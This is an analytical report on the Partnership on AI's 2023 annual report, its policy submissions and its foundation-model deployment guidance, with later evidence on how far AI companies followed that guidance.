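# The Partnership on AI's 2023 Annual Report and Its Guidance for Deploying Foundation Models

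## The Partnership on AI, its report on 2023 and its policy work

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation that brings companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups together to write guidance on building and using artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, according to PAI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline for its tenth anniversary. PAI has no regulatory power and its guidance is voluntary. Its member organisations, which it calls partners, do not commit to following any of its guidance by joining.

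Much of PAI's work in 2023 concerned foundation models. These are AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many applications. In October 2023 PAI released its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment (the deployment guidance), which contains 22 guidelines for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models which others may build on. In February it had launched its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media (the Synthetic Media Framework), which deals with making and sharing media that AI has generated or altered. The Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024), its annual report on 2023, covers both, along with the year's policy work. PAI published the report on 1 March 2024.

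### Members, money and the board

In *Meeting the Moment*, PAI counted 119 partners in 17 countries: 19 from industry, 26 from academia and 74 from civil society. PAI had given the total as 104 in mid-October 2023, and it reached 128 in 2024.

Companies made up about a sixth of the membership but supplied more than half of PAI's income, according to two later reports. The next year's report, *Principles to Practice*, gives a split of 80% corporate, 14% philanthropic and 6% other. (It gives the same three percentages for spending, so one set may be a layout error.) PAI's report on 2025 puts the corporate share at 53% and philanthropy at 47%. Neither report shows how much of the money came from model providers. PAI spent $8 million in 2023, of which $5.2 million went on programmes, research and policy, $1.7 million on governance and administration, and $1.1 million on partnership development.

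Companies also held most of the board seats. Of the 14 directors whom PAI thanked in the 2023 report, eight worked for companies: Apple, Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Intel, Amazon, IBM and OpenAI. The chair came from Apple and one of the two vice-chairs from Meta. The other six directors came from organizations such as the BBC, the MacArthur Foundation and the Brookings Institution.

PAI's partner list puts OpenAI under civil society, presumably because a nonprofit founded and headed it, so the figure of 74 includes one of the largest model providers in the world. The list counts DeepMind and Google as two industry partners, although Google owns DeepMind. Anthropic, another leading model provider, is not on this list or the one in PAI's report on 2025, so membership cannot explain why Anthropic does anything that the deployment guidance recommends.

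PAI describes itself as neither an industry or trade group nor an advocacy organisation. Its board and income do not show that companies dictated what it wrote, but they do mean that praise for the guidance often came from people connected to PAI. The annual report's page on the deployment guidance has two testimonials, one from Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta and vice-chair of PAI's board, and one from Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on PAI's steering committee for safety-critical AI. Neither testimonial is independent, though PAI disclosed both speakers' roles beside the quotations.

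### What the annual report counts

The report opens with a letter from PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, and a month-by-month timeline. It then has a page on each of the year's three main publications: the Synthetic Media Framework, the deployment guidance, and guidelines from June on how AI might affect jobs and wages. Shorter notes cover a guide for newsrooms buying AI tools, a white paper on privacy written with Apple, and a task force on inclusive AI. A page of statistics, the finances and the list of partners follow.

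PAI grouped the statistics under four aims. For "encouraging policy innovation by governments", it counted briefings for policymakers, written evidence, new affiliations with bodies such as the OECD, and officials who came to its events. For "fostering changes in practice", it counted its areas of focus, its new resources, the downloads of those resources, and their supporters or endorsers. None of these measures shows whether anyone changed their practices, since people can download or endorse a resource without acting on it.

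A test of the guidance's effect on behaviour would record what each model provider did about one recommended practice before and after the guidance, and compare PAI's partners with other companies. Even a clear rise in adoption would not prove that PAI caused it, since a company can adopt a practice because of a new law, a customer's demand or a rival's example. The annual report contains no such test, but the deployment guidance was only about four months old when the report came out, so there was little to measure yet.

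The report comes closest to showing how companies acted when it cites OpenAI's commitment, during the development of GPT-4, to PAI's older guidelines on sourcing "data enrichment", the work of labelling and checking data for AI systems. This is better evidence than a download count because it ties a named company to a named document, but it is still a commitment, and the report has no figures on what changed for the workers. PAI also promised case studies from the organisations that had signed the Synthetic Media Framework.

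Some of the counts are also imprecise. On one page, PAI credits the deployment guidance to more than 50 "experts and model providers" and to more than 50 "organizations", which are different units. This matters more here than in most annual reports because the counts are most of the evidence.

PAI's position has since moved closer to this criticism. In its anniversary timeline, PAI wrote that its second decade would require "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept", and announced a yearly study of whether the actions organisations report are producing real-world results.

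### Meetings with governments

PAI treated 2023 as the year it entered public policy, and the report lists three meetings with officials between July and November. The earliest was a roundtable for partners with the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The timing made sense because NTIA's *AI Accountability Announcement and Panel Discussion* (2023) had opened an inquiry in April into which policies would help people trust that AI systems work as claimed and do no harm. PAI submitted a written response on 1 June, according to its list of policy submissions, and NTIA published its accountability report the following March. It is harder to establish what partners asked for at the roundtable, because the annual report has only one line on it in the timeline and another in the text, with no agenda or outcome. Alan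 Davidson, who led NTIA, later praised PAI's gatherings in a quotation that PAI printed in its 2024 report, but this is evidence of little beyond good relations.

The second meeting was PAI's first Policy Forum. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*, it took place in London on 24 and 25 October as part of the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit. The page for the next forum, the Partnership on AI's *AI Policy Forum* (2024), also gives London as the location, although the anniversary timeline lists New York. Government participants from ten countries attended. PAI released the deployment guidance the same month and credited it with laying the groundwork for the forum. It also appointed 14 experts to a new committee to steer its policy work.

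The London forum led mostly to more work by PAI, which held a second forum in New York in September 2024 and compared the documentation that eight policy frameworks require for foundation models. The comparison addresses the problem that a provider selling a model in many countries may have to describe it in several incompatible ways. But PAI's reports do not name any government that changed a policy as a result of the London forum.

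The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The annual report mentions only that Finlay attended "to represent civil society", but her own account, the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, adds that she chaired the roundtable on what national policymakers should do about the risks and opportunities of AI. She set out six takeaways from the discussion, and wrote that participants recognised that governments should not treat regulation and innovation, or present and future harms, as either-or choices. Afterwards, she asked for public comments on the deployment guidance and a role for outside groups in checking that governments and companies kept the promises they had made at the summit.

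At the summit, twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a commitment to an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced models. Governments also announced an international scientific report on those models, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Finlay rightly claimed no credit for PAI, since the declaration appeared on the first day, leaving little room for a summit roundtable to have influenced it. The phrase "represent civil society" is also slightly awkward when applied to the head of an organisation whose chair worked for Apple and whose board had a corporate majority. PAI is better placed to relay views between companies and their critics than to speak for the critics.

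### The comment on AI in campaign advertisements

PAI most clearly asked a government for a specific decision in its comment to the Federal Election Commission, the US agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. The report's timeline lists the comment under November 2023, but the document is dated 16 October.

The matter had begun in July 2023, when the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Commission to amend its regulation on "fraudulent misrepresentation." Federal law forbids two forms of it. A candidate or the candidate's agents may not pretend to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them, and nobody may pretend to act for a candidate or party to raise money. Public Citizen asked for the first ban to cover candidates who misrepresented their opponents through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the advertisement clearly disclosed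 that AI had made the content and that it showed no real event. The Commission's chairman, Sean Cooksey, later noted that the commissioners had voted unanimously to seek public comment on the petition.

The Partnership on AI (2023) recommended that the Commission accept the amendment because people with little technical skill could now make convincing fakes quickly and at scale. It pointed to AI-made material in that year's elections in Turkey and Slovakia. In Slovakia, a fabricated recording depicted a party leader discussing vote-buying with a journalist. The Partnership asked the Commission to allow for satire. It also proposed disclosure, the central practice of the Synthetic Media Framework, as a means of enforcement, but conceded that people intent on deception might remove the disclosure signals.

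Two passages in the comment conflict with PAI's usual position, or at least complicate it. PAI mainly produces voluntary guidance, yet it wrote that self-regulation "is not sufficient to deal with malicious synthetic media". It also asked for a rule specific to AI while holding that the harm was not limited to AI. It wrote that it was still more worried about low-tech manipulation, such as real footage in a false context, than about AI, and the Framework's definition of synthetic media deliberately leaves room for media altered without AI.

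The Commission took the opposite approach, voting on 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, not to begin a rulemaking. The vote on the notice of that decision was 5 to 1, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the Federal Election Commission reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to every means of committing the fraud it describes, so the agency would deal with AI case by case. The notice mentions more than 2,000 comments from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups and private citizens, but does not name PAI.

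Instead of the amendment, the Commission adopted an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without changing the regulation. The Federal Election Commission's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) states that the ban applies whether the fraud uses AI-assisted media, forged signatures or any other method. This gave PAI part of what it wanted, confirmation that the law still applies when AI is used. But the rule lacks the petition's disclosure test, under which campaigns would have known in advance that an unlabelled fake of an opponent fell within the ban. There is also no sign that PAI's comment, one of thousands, influenced the Commission's decision to compromise. State legislatures went further. Two commissioners noted in the Federal Election Commission's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024)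 that more than a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign advertisements that year.

### What US agencies took from PAI's work

In its 2024 report, PAI used citations as a different measure of its influence. It listed three documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and others from NTIA, the Labor and State Departments and the aid agency USAID. PAI said these demonstrated the impact of its work. Two of the three NIST documents were public drafts.

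A citation shows that officials knew of a work and found it useful for supporting a point. Showing that PAI shaped a rule would take more evidence, such as wording added to the final text after PAI asked for it, or an agency's statement that PAI's argument had changed its position. Two of the documents on the list illustrate the difference between being cited and shaping a rule.

The first is the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which suggests actions that organisations can take against a dozen kinds of risk. Two of its roughly one hundred references are PAI publications. One analyses the companies and other actors in the generative AI supply chain. The other is a glossary of "indirect disclosure", meaning signals embedded in a file, such as a watermark or metadata, that software can read and viewers may not notice. NIST links to the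 glossary in an appendix on tracing where content comes from. PAI had told the Election Commission in 2023 that it was preparing a taxonomy of such methods, and NIST seems to have found that kind of work useful. NIST drew on PAI only for help with vocabulary, though, and cited neither the deployment guidance nor the Synthetic Media Framework. NIST states that its references are for information only and imply no endorsement. Its framework is also voluntary, so companies need not follow either NIST's document or PAI's glossary.

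The second, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), deals with a dispute over releasing model weights that also appears in the deployment guidance. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. NTIA had asked the public whether the government should restrict such releases and received 332 comments. The report quotes PAI's comment in at least two endnotes. One supports the statement that a developer who has released weights cannot take them back or moderate their use. The other supports the idea that officials should consider marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already make possible.

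Marginal risk is central to NTIA's analysis, so the agency and PAI agreed on this point. But NTIA would almost certainly have reached the same view without PAI's comment. The endnote quotes 17 commenters on marginal risk, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce, and cites an academic paper that had set out a framework for it. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but did not rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act. These recommendations were addressed to the President and placed no duty on any model provider.

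## What the deployment guidance asks of AI developers

The deployment guidance is voluntary for model providers, as NTIA's recommendations were, but it is PAI's most detailed statement of how a company should build, test, release and monitor a foundation model.

### How PAI wrote it

The work began in December 2022, when PAI formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI with members from the American Civil Liberties Union, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and other organisations. In a mid-2023 statement, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, PAI still called the planned document the "Shared Protocols".

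Drafting formally started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted, and a working group developed the text over the summer. The website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists the group's 15 members. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two worked for the Partnership on AI (PAI), and five came from research and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None came from a workers' organisation, although the guidance covers the pay of data workers. PAI says that more than 40 institutions took part in the wider process, and warns readers not to take the text as the view of any contributor or organisation. Having an employee in the group did not commit OpenAI, for example, to anything.

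PAI hoped that model providers would use the process to share "emerging internal best practices", so some guidelines may describe what companies were already doing. If a company's conduct later matches the guidance, that may be because the company shaped the text, not because the guidance influenced the company. This applies even to Anthropic, which was not a partner but had people on both the steering committee and the working group.

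The Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance for public comment on 24 October 2023, at its London forum. The comment period ran until 15 January 2024, and PAI expected to publish an updated version that spring.

### From model to checklist

PAI wanted to hold different models to different standards, so the website works like a short questionnaire. A provider first chooses one of three model types. Specialised narrow-purpose models do a tightly limited task with less potential for harm, such as generating music. Advanced narrow and general-purpose models include chatbots, image generators, voice-cloning models and narrow models for risky fields such as biology. Paradigm-shifting or frontier models are general-purpose models that "significantly advance capabilities" beyond the current state of the art. A provider whose model fits more than one type should choose the more capable type.

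The provider then chooses one of four release types:

- Open access, where anyone can obtain at least the model's weights.
- Restricted access, where people use the model through the provider's own website or an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's computers.
- Closed development, where only staff and a few outside testers can use the model.
- Research release, where the provider shares a limited model to demonstrate an idea.

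Finally, the provider considers whether the release is a major update to an existing model, such as one that adds video to a text-only system. If so, PAI encourages the provider to go through the relevant guidelines again. The website then lists the guidelines for that combination of model and release. Most guidelines have baseline practices, which PAI describes as the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

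A count of the guidelines on the website gives these totals:

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Research release | Closed development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 13 | 8 |

PAI says the guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and for more widely available ones. The number of guidelines mostly rises with capability, but not from restricted to open access. A specialised model gets one fewer guideline if its weights are open. The omitted guideline is about helping third parties inspect the model and its training data. PAI may have reasoned that anyone can inspect open weights, but a provider can publish weights and keep the training data secret.

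The frontier category is also odd. PAI put GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama, the best-known models of 2023, in the middle type. Its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models", so it named no existing product to which all 22 guidelines applied. But one of the four questions for identifying a frontier model is whether the provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. The website suggests that a yes to any of the four may be enough, in which case a fairly weak AI agent that can send emails would count as a frontier model. Providers classify their own models, and nobody reviews the choice.

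### Two models compared

Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, a company that publishes the weights of a music generator has ten guidelines to follow. It should look for new risks, test its security, set up risk management and evaluate the model internally. It should also publish the main facts about the model, write documentation for developers, add safeguards and monitor how people use it. The last two guidelines cover fair treatment of data workers and a channel for user feedback.

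The second company gets the same ten guidelines and twelve more. The additions include outside evaluation, incident reporting, a policy for retiring the model, human rights assessments and disclosure of severe risks to the labour market.

The wording of the shared guidelines also differs between the two companies. The music company has no baseline practices for monitoring. PAI recommends only that it "consider lightweight ongoing monitoring of user feedback", for instance by reading public forums and the pages where people download the model. The frontier company's baseline includes ongoing monitoring of performance, fairness, misuse and the risks of combining the model with others, as well as a process for responding to problems, which may mean restricting or retiring the model. The difference is partly about risk and partly about what each company can see, since a provider can observe how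 a model is used when it runs the model on its own computers, but mostly cannot once it has given away the weights.

### The guidelines that ask the most

In the October 2023 PDF version, the Partnership on AI numbered the guidelines and put them in four groups. Five cover research and development, six cover the period before release, four cover the period after release, and seven cover effects on society throughout a model's life.

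This breadth follows from a map in the same document, where PAI sorted risks in two ways. It separated risks in the model itself, such as bias in its training data, from risks in the applications that others build on it. It also separated known risks, which people have observed and understand fairly well, from speculative ones. The map includes hate speech, invented facts, fraud, environmental damage, the treatment of data workers and help with making bioweapons. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the project at PAI, said that the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". The map has no entry for a system that escapes its operators' control, a central worry for many safety researchers, though PAI notes that the map does not show every risk.

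The most unusual guideline is the "pre-systems card". Companies often publish a system card when they release a model, describing its tests and limits. A provider would write a pre-systems card before research begins, setting out its approach to training data, the tests it plans and the team responsible, and would update it along the way. This could be very useful because outsiders could compare what a company planned with what it did. But the baseline practices include only sending the card to regulators "where required", not publishing it. Sharing it with independent experts is a recommended practice, so a company could meet the baseline without anyone outside reading the card. Writing a "safety case", an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop, is also only a recommended practice.

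Under PAI's guidance, a frontier provider should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test the model properly before release, and should consult independent parties to audit it. The provider should change its release plans based on their findings. PAI admits that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge", and does not say how much access or time is enough.

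The "key ingredient list" is a public account of what went into a model, which can include the computing power, the number of parameters, the architecture and the approach to training data. Providers should also publish how they tested the model and what they found. PAI allows an exception to the ingredient list for frontier models where sharing the information "carries sufficient risk of harm". Advanced and specialised models have no such exception, so the makers of the most capable models can withhold the most. There is a decent reason for the exception, since details of a dangerous model might help someone copy it. But a company that wanted secrecy for commercial reasons could also use the exception, and PAI does not ask anyone to check.

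For incident reporting, providers should create secure channels for staff and outsiders to raise safety concerns. They should also notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI does not give the criteria, and it acknowledges in a note beside the guideline that baseline practices in this area are still emerging.

The guideline on data workers appears in all eleven lists. Providers should pay the people who label and check data more than the local living wage, or hire vendors that do. Workers should also get clear instructions, be able to opt out of tasks and have a simple way to report problems. This is in principle one of the easier guidelines to test, because a wage is a number. An outsider would still need a vendor's pay records and an agreed estimate of the local living wage, and the guideline does not specify an estimate.

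### Releasing model weights

On the website, a provider that selects a frontier model and open access gets no guidelines. Instead, the Partnership on AI advises providers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in how they manage the risks. It adds that open access may become viable over time if they can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

This advice is sensible, but a company that ignored it and published a frontier model's weights would have less guidance from PAI than the maker of a music generator. PAI also does not say who should judge whether safeguards are adequate. A later PAI report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), acknowledged that risk thresholds for withholding weights were "not yet articulated".

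Joelle Pineau of Meta, then the leading American company releasing open models, called the guidance one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models "through an open approach". Meta had little to lose by praising it, as PAI had put the company's Llama models in the middle type, where providers can publish weights immediately if they follow the 19 guidelines.

The strongest concern about open weights is that a mistake is permanent. This matters most for frontier models because, as the Partnership on AI (2024) told NTIA, their dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. A company that discovers one can restrict access if the model is behind an API, but can do very little if the weights are public. Srikumar and colleagues explained that people can fine-tune an open model (train it further on new data) to get around its safeguards, and can run many such models on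 fairly cheap hardware without being monitored.

People do remove safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has thousands of versions of advanced open models with every guardrail deliberately removed. PAI's working group was familiar with this worry. One member came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researcher Elizabeth Seger led a paper on the subject. IAPS, a think tank whose staff helped write the paper, published a summary, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which weighs the benefits of outside oversight and faster progress against a growing potential for misuse.

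On the opposing side, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that open models posed much marginal risk, the standard that NTIA later adopted. Studies had warned, for example, that language models could give out information about bioweapons, but the same information was on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and considerable skill. Open models also spread power more widely and let independent researchers examine them. The paper describes PAI's guidance as recommending against open release of the most capable models, which is roughly right but leaves out the word "initially".

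Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that the best-documented harms from open models were sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The image generators behind them need far less computing power to train than the largest models, so licensing large models would not have stopped these harms. PAI's caution about frontier models would not have stopped them either, because PAI puts image generators in its middle type. The evidence on bioweapons was weak in 2023, but that is a poor reason to publish the weights of a model whose abilities nobody has tested. PAI's approach of restricting such models first and opening them later seems right, but it has no test for when to open them.

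PAI's own public statements leaned towards openness. In its comment to NTIA, it argued that any special restrictions on open models should depend on their marginal risk. In August 2024, its chief executive, Finlay, and Mozilla's president, Surman, defended open source in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source*.

### The 2024 revision

The update that PAI had planned for spring 2024 came out in parts. Public commenters had stressed that model providers could not be responsible for everything, particularly once other people could alter their models. In April, PAI and GitHub held a workshop on open models, which led to the July report by Srikumar and colleagues.

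The report describes a "value chain", the series of organisations between the raw materials of a model and its users. Providers train the model, adapters fine-tune it for a particular purpose, hosting services make it available for download, and application developers build products with it. Each can prevent harm in different ways. To reduce sexual images made without consent, a provider can screen its training data, an adapter can add filters, a hosting service can remove models designed to make such images, and an application developer can let users report them. The report sets out 15 strategies of this kind, of which ten aim to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

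Some of the strategies have acknowledged weaknesses. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce it, and a strict licence may push users towards models with looser terms. A hosting service can review models before people upload them, but this could make it a publisher instead of a neutral platform. GitHub, the co-host, had a stake in this last question, since it hosts about 1.6 million AI-related repositories, according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024).

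In November 2024, the Partnership on AI (PAI) turned the guidance into three checklists. Its post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* presented them as lessons for the European Union, which was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. PAI's page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists nothing after that post.

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* keeps all 22 guidelines in its checklist for frontier models with restricted access. For advanced open models, it replaces the website's 19 guidelines with the 15 strategies from July. This change adds duties for adapters, hosts and application developers, but removes the division into baseline and recommended practices, as well as the living wage, human rights assessments and environmental reporting. The website still has the older list, so providers of open models can choose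 between two sets of advice from the Partnership on AI, and the newer one is less demanding on social questions.

One change clearly improved the guidance. The 2023 baseline for advanced open models included safety features that people cannot easily remove after release, a standard that providers did not yet know how to meet. In the 2024 checklist, PAI instead says that providers should invest in research on such features, and that this research is at an early stage.

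The third checklist covers frontier models in closed development. On the website, this had meant models that a company was still building and testing in private. By November, PAI was using the term for models that companies put directly into their products without releasing them separately, and it expected this practice to become more common. Yet the checklist has only eight guidelines, and none covers external evaluation, monitoring or incident reporting. People who use a model inside a product need those protections as much as people who use one through an API.

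It is also unclear whether these companies should write a pre-systems card. The November checklist leaves the card out. The website's list for closed frontier models includes the full text of the guideline on the card, but under the security heading, where someone seems to have pasted it by mistake.

### Judging whether a company complies

Many of the practices depend on words that companies can interpret for themselves, so two companies could do quite different things and both truthfully say they followed the guidance. Cybersecurity should be "comprehensive", audits should follow "prevailing best practices", and several practices apply only "as appropriate". The definition of a frontier model also became looser in 2024, when PAI wrote that a model "could be considered" one if it met "at least some" of the criteria.

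In its mid-2023 statement, the Partnership on AI wrote that nobody could anticipate all the risks of large models or know the definitive ways to deal with them. It therefore planned a "living document" that it could revise as people learned more, and described the guidelines as a framework for further work, not a full set of instructions. This is a fair defence of the guidance's vague technical standards, since a precise security rule from 2023 might have been useless within a year.

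That defence is weaker for the other gaps. PAI did not need to predict the future of AI to say who should see a pre-systems card, or to ask a company to explain publicly when it uses an exception. The gaps are also hard to reconcile with PAI's statement to NTIA that voluntary frameworks like this one provide "benchmarks" for safe deployment. Outsiders can use a benchmark only if they can tell whether a company has met it. PAI could have kept the technical standards flexible and still asked each provider to publish which model type it had chosen, which practices it had followed and which it had skipped.

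## How far AI companies followed the deployment guidance

In its 2023 annual report, the Partnership on AI counted more than ten endorsements of the deployment guidance and three citations of it by partners.

### Endorsements and citations

The Partnership on AI's press release for the guidance includes eight messages of support. Six came from members of PAI's board, who worked for Apple, the BBC, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The other two came from Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on the steering committee, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who belonged to the working group that wrote the text. Most of these supporters praised PAI for bringing different groups together, and none promised that their organisation would follow the guidance. Bhandari's message began "we urgently need updated regulation", but PAI cut that clause when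 it reprinted the message in the annual report.

PAI counted 18 organisations that had signed on to its Synthetic Media Framework. The annual report has no such count for the deployment guidance, which suggests that no company had formally committed to it by early 2024.

PAI did not identify the three citations either. One may be in the safety policies that Microsoft published in October 2023, when the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their practices in nine areas before its summit. The government listed responses from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's response mentioned the deployment guidance twice, under information sharing and under research. Both times Microsoft said it had contributed to the guidance, but it did not say it followed it.

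Meta's response does not mention the guidance, but it is dated 20 October, four days before PAI released the text. Meta (2023) described itself as a signatory of the Synthetic Media Framework, so it was willing to cite PAI work that it had signed.

### PAI's checks on what companies did

PAI first measured companies' conduct in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), a report by two of its staff, Pratt and Tanjaya. The report reviewed public information on 12 model providers as of November 2024, about a year after the guidance came out. It covered only what providers do once a model is in use: sharing information on how people use it, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It divided these four areas into 18 processes and rated each process by the number of providers that had adopted it.

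| Adoption | Providers, out of 12 | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted third parties; watermarks or other identifiers that the provider tracks; systematic reporting of incidents to a third party |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only partial adoption | Usage statistics; information on applications built with the model; reporting on labour, on the environment and on synthetic content; summaries of incidents and violations; explaining what happens after feedback; incentives to give feedback |
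| Medium | 4 to 6 | Disclosing researchers' access; monitoring for incidents; monitoring for policy violations; summaries of user feedback |
| High | 7 to 12 | Disclosing how to give feedback; disclosing funding or staff for work on effects on society |
| Not rated | – | Surveys of how people use the model |

Eleven of the 17 rated processes had low adoption or none. Providers were much better at collecting information than at releasing it. For example, several monitored for misuse, but few published even a summary of what they found. The guidance recommends incident reporting, yet a year later Pratt and Tanjaya found no provider that systematically reported incidents to any third party.

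The scale is generous, since it rates a process as high when only seven of twelve providers have adopted it. It also ignores how well providers carry out a process. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledged that two companies could both monitor for violations while one caught far more than the other. They assessed the two kinds of monitoring together because what companies call "abuse monitoring" could cover both, so the four medium ratings rest on three assessments.

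Microsoft had told the British government in 2023 that Bing Image Creator automatically disclosed that its images came from AI, and Meta had described a visible watermark on its own generator's images. Pratt and Tanjaya probably still rated watermarks as none because they were looking for identifiers that help a provider trace how people use a model, and listed Microsoft and Meta by their language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1.

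All 12 providers were asked to check the findings and add information, but Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond. OpenAI's silence is notable because it helped write the guidance. Some ratings could be too low, since companies that did not reply may be doing more than they have made public.

More seriously, the check covers only part of the guidance. It leaves out pre-systems cards, testing before release, security and data workers' wages. PAI also didn't take a baseline measurement before October 2023.

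Pratt and Tanjaya gave several reasons for the poor results. There were no agreed templates or definitions, and companies engaged in "finger-pointing" over who should document what. Sharing usage data could help competitors, and openness could invite lawsuits. Makers of open models often could not see how people used the models. Companies had made significant progress only where they had a business reason to, such as collecting feedback to train their models. Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that governments might need to write rules. PAI had made a similar point to the Federal Election Commission about the limits of self-regulation.

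The second check came out in April 2026. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents and used 19 processes this time. They covered 13 providers, adding Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek and dropping Inflection and BigCode, an open research project.

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that unnamed "practice leaders" made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on research, feedback and incidents. The rest of the field made moderate progress on research and feedback but limited progress on incidents. The report's web page rates their progress on usage information "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The leaders are ahead on either rating, but the difference matters for judging whether the practice is spreading beyond a few companies.

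These ratings cannot be compared with the earlier ones to show a trend, because the first report counted how many providers had adopted a process by a certain date, while the second graded how much progress providers had made. "Moderate progress" could describe a company that started with almost nothing.

The public now has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but it is still unknown how common other misuse is. They disclose some security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society.

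In their first report, Pratt and Tanjaya recommended Anthropic as the example for companies that wanted to share usage data. Anthropic had published analyses of how people used its models, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. It was not a PAI partner.

### What outsiders measured

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models and practices, is the closest outside check on the "key ingredient list", PAI's guideline on disclosing what went into a model. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's analysis of Stanford's wider AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the decline to 2025 and notes that transparency had improved the year before.

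Part of that fall may come from a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, requiring disclosures to be useful, adding new topics, and paying more attention to how companies operate. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points. But the analysis from Fudan also found that major developers kept reducing what they disclosed about training data and parameter counts, two of the items in PAI's list. Disclosure probably did fall, though the scores may overstate how much.

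The index also allows a rough comparison between PAI's partners and other companies. The Stanford researchers asked every company for a report on its own transparency, but had to gather the information themselves for six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. None of the six was on PAI's 2023 list of partners. Membership may encourage disclosure, but companies already inclined to disclose information may also be more likely to join.

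The guidance asks makers of advanced models to report on environmental impact, but the evidence suggests that this reporting has declined. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares what developers publish about their own models with what academics and nonprofits find. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had decreased over time on environmental impact and bias. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content better, but only developers have authoritative information on matters such as where their data came from or who moderated content for them.

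The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a broader measure, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is an advocacy group and was a PAI partner in 2023. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were higher for sharing information (a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind) than for assessing risk (a C+ for all three). The institute also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments.

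The four highest-graded companies all had staff in the working group that wrote PAI's guidance, and none of the other five did. The more likely explanation is that companies that already employed many safety specialists sent some of them to PAI, which had asked for the companies' existing practices. Taking part may instead have made companies more careful.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

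Companies had many other reasons to do what PAI recommended. In July 2023, three months before the guidance came out, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. These covered red teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All of these commitments overlap with PAI's guidelines.

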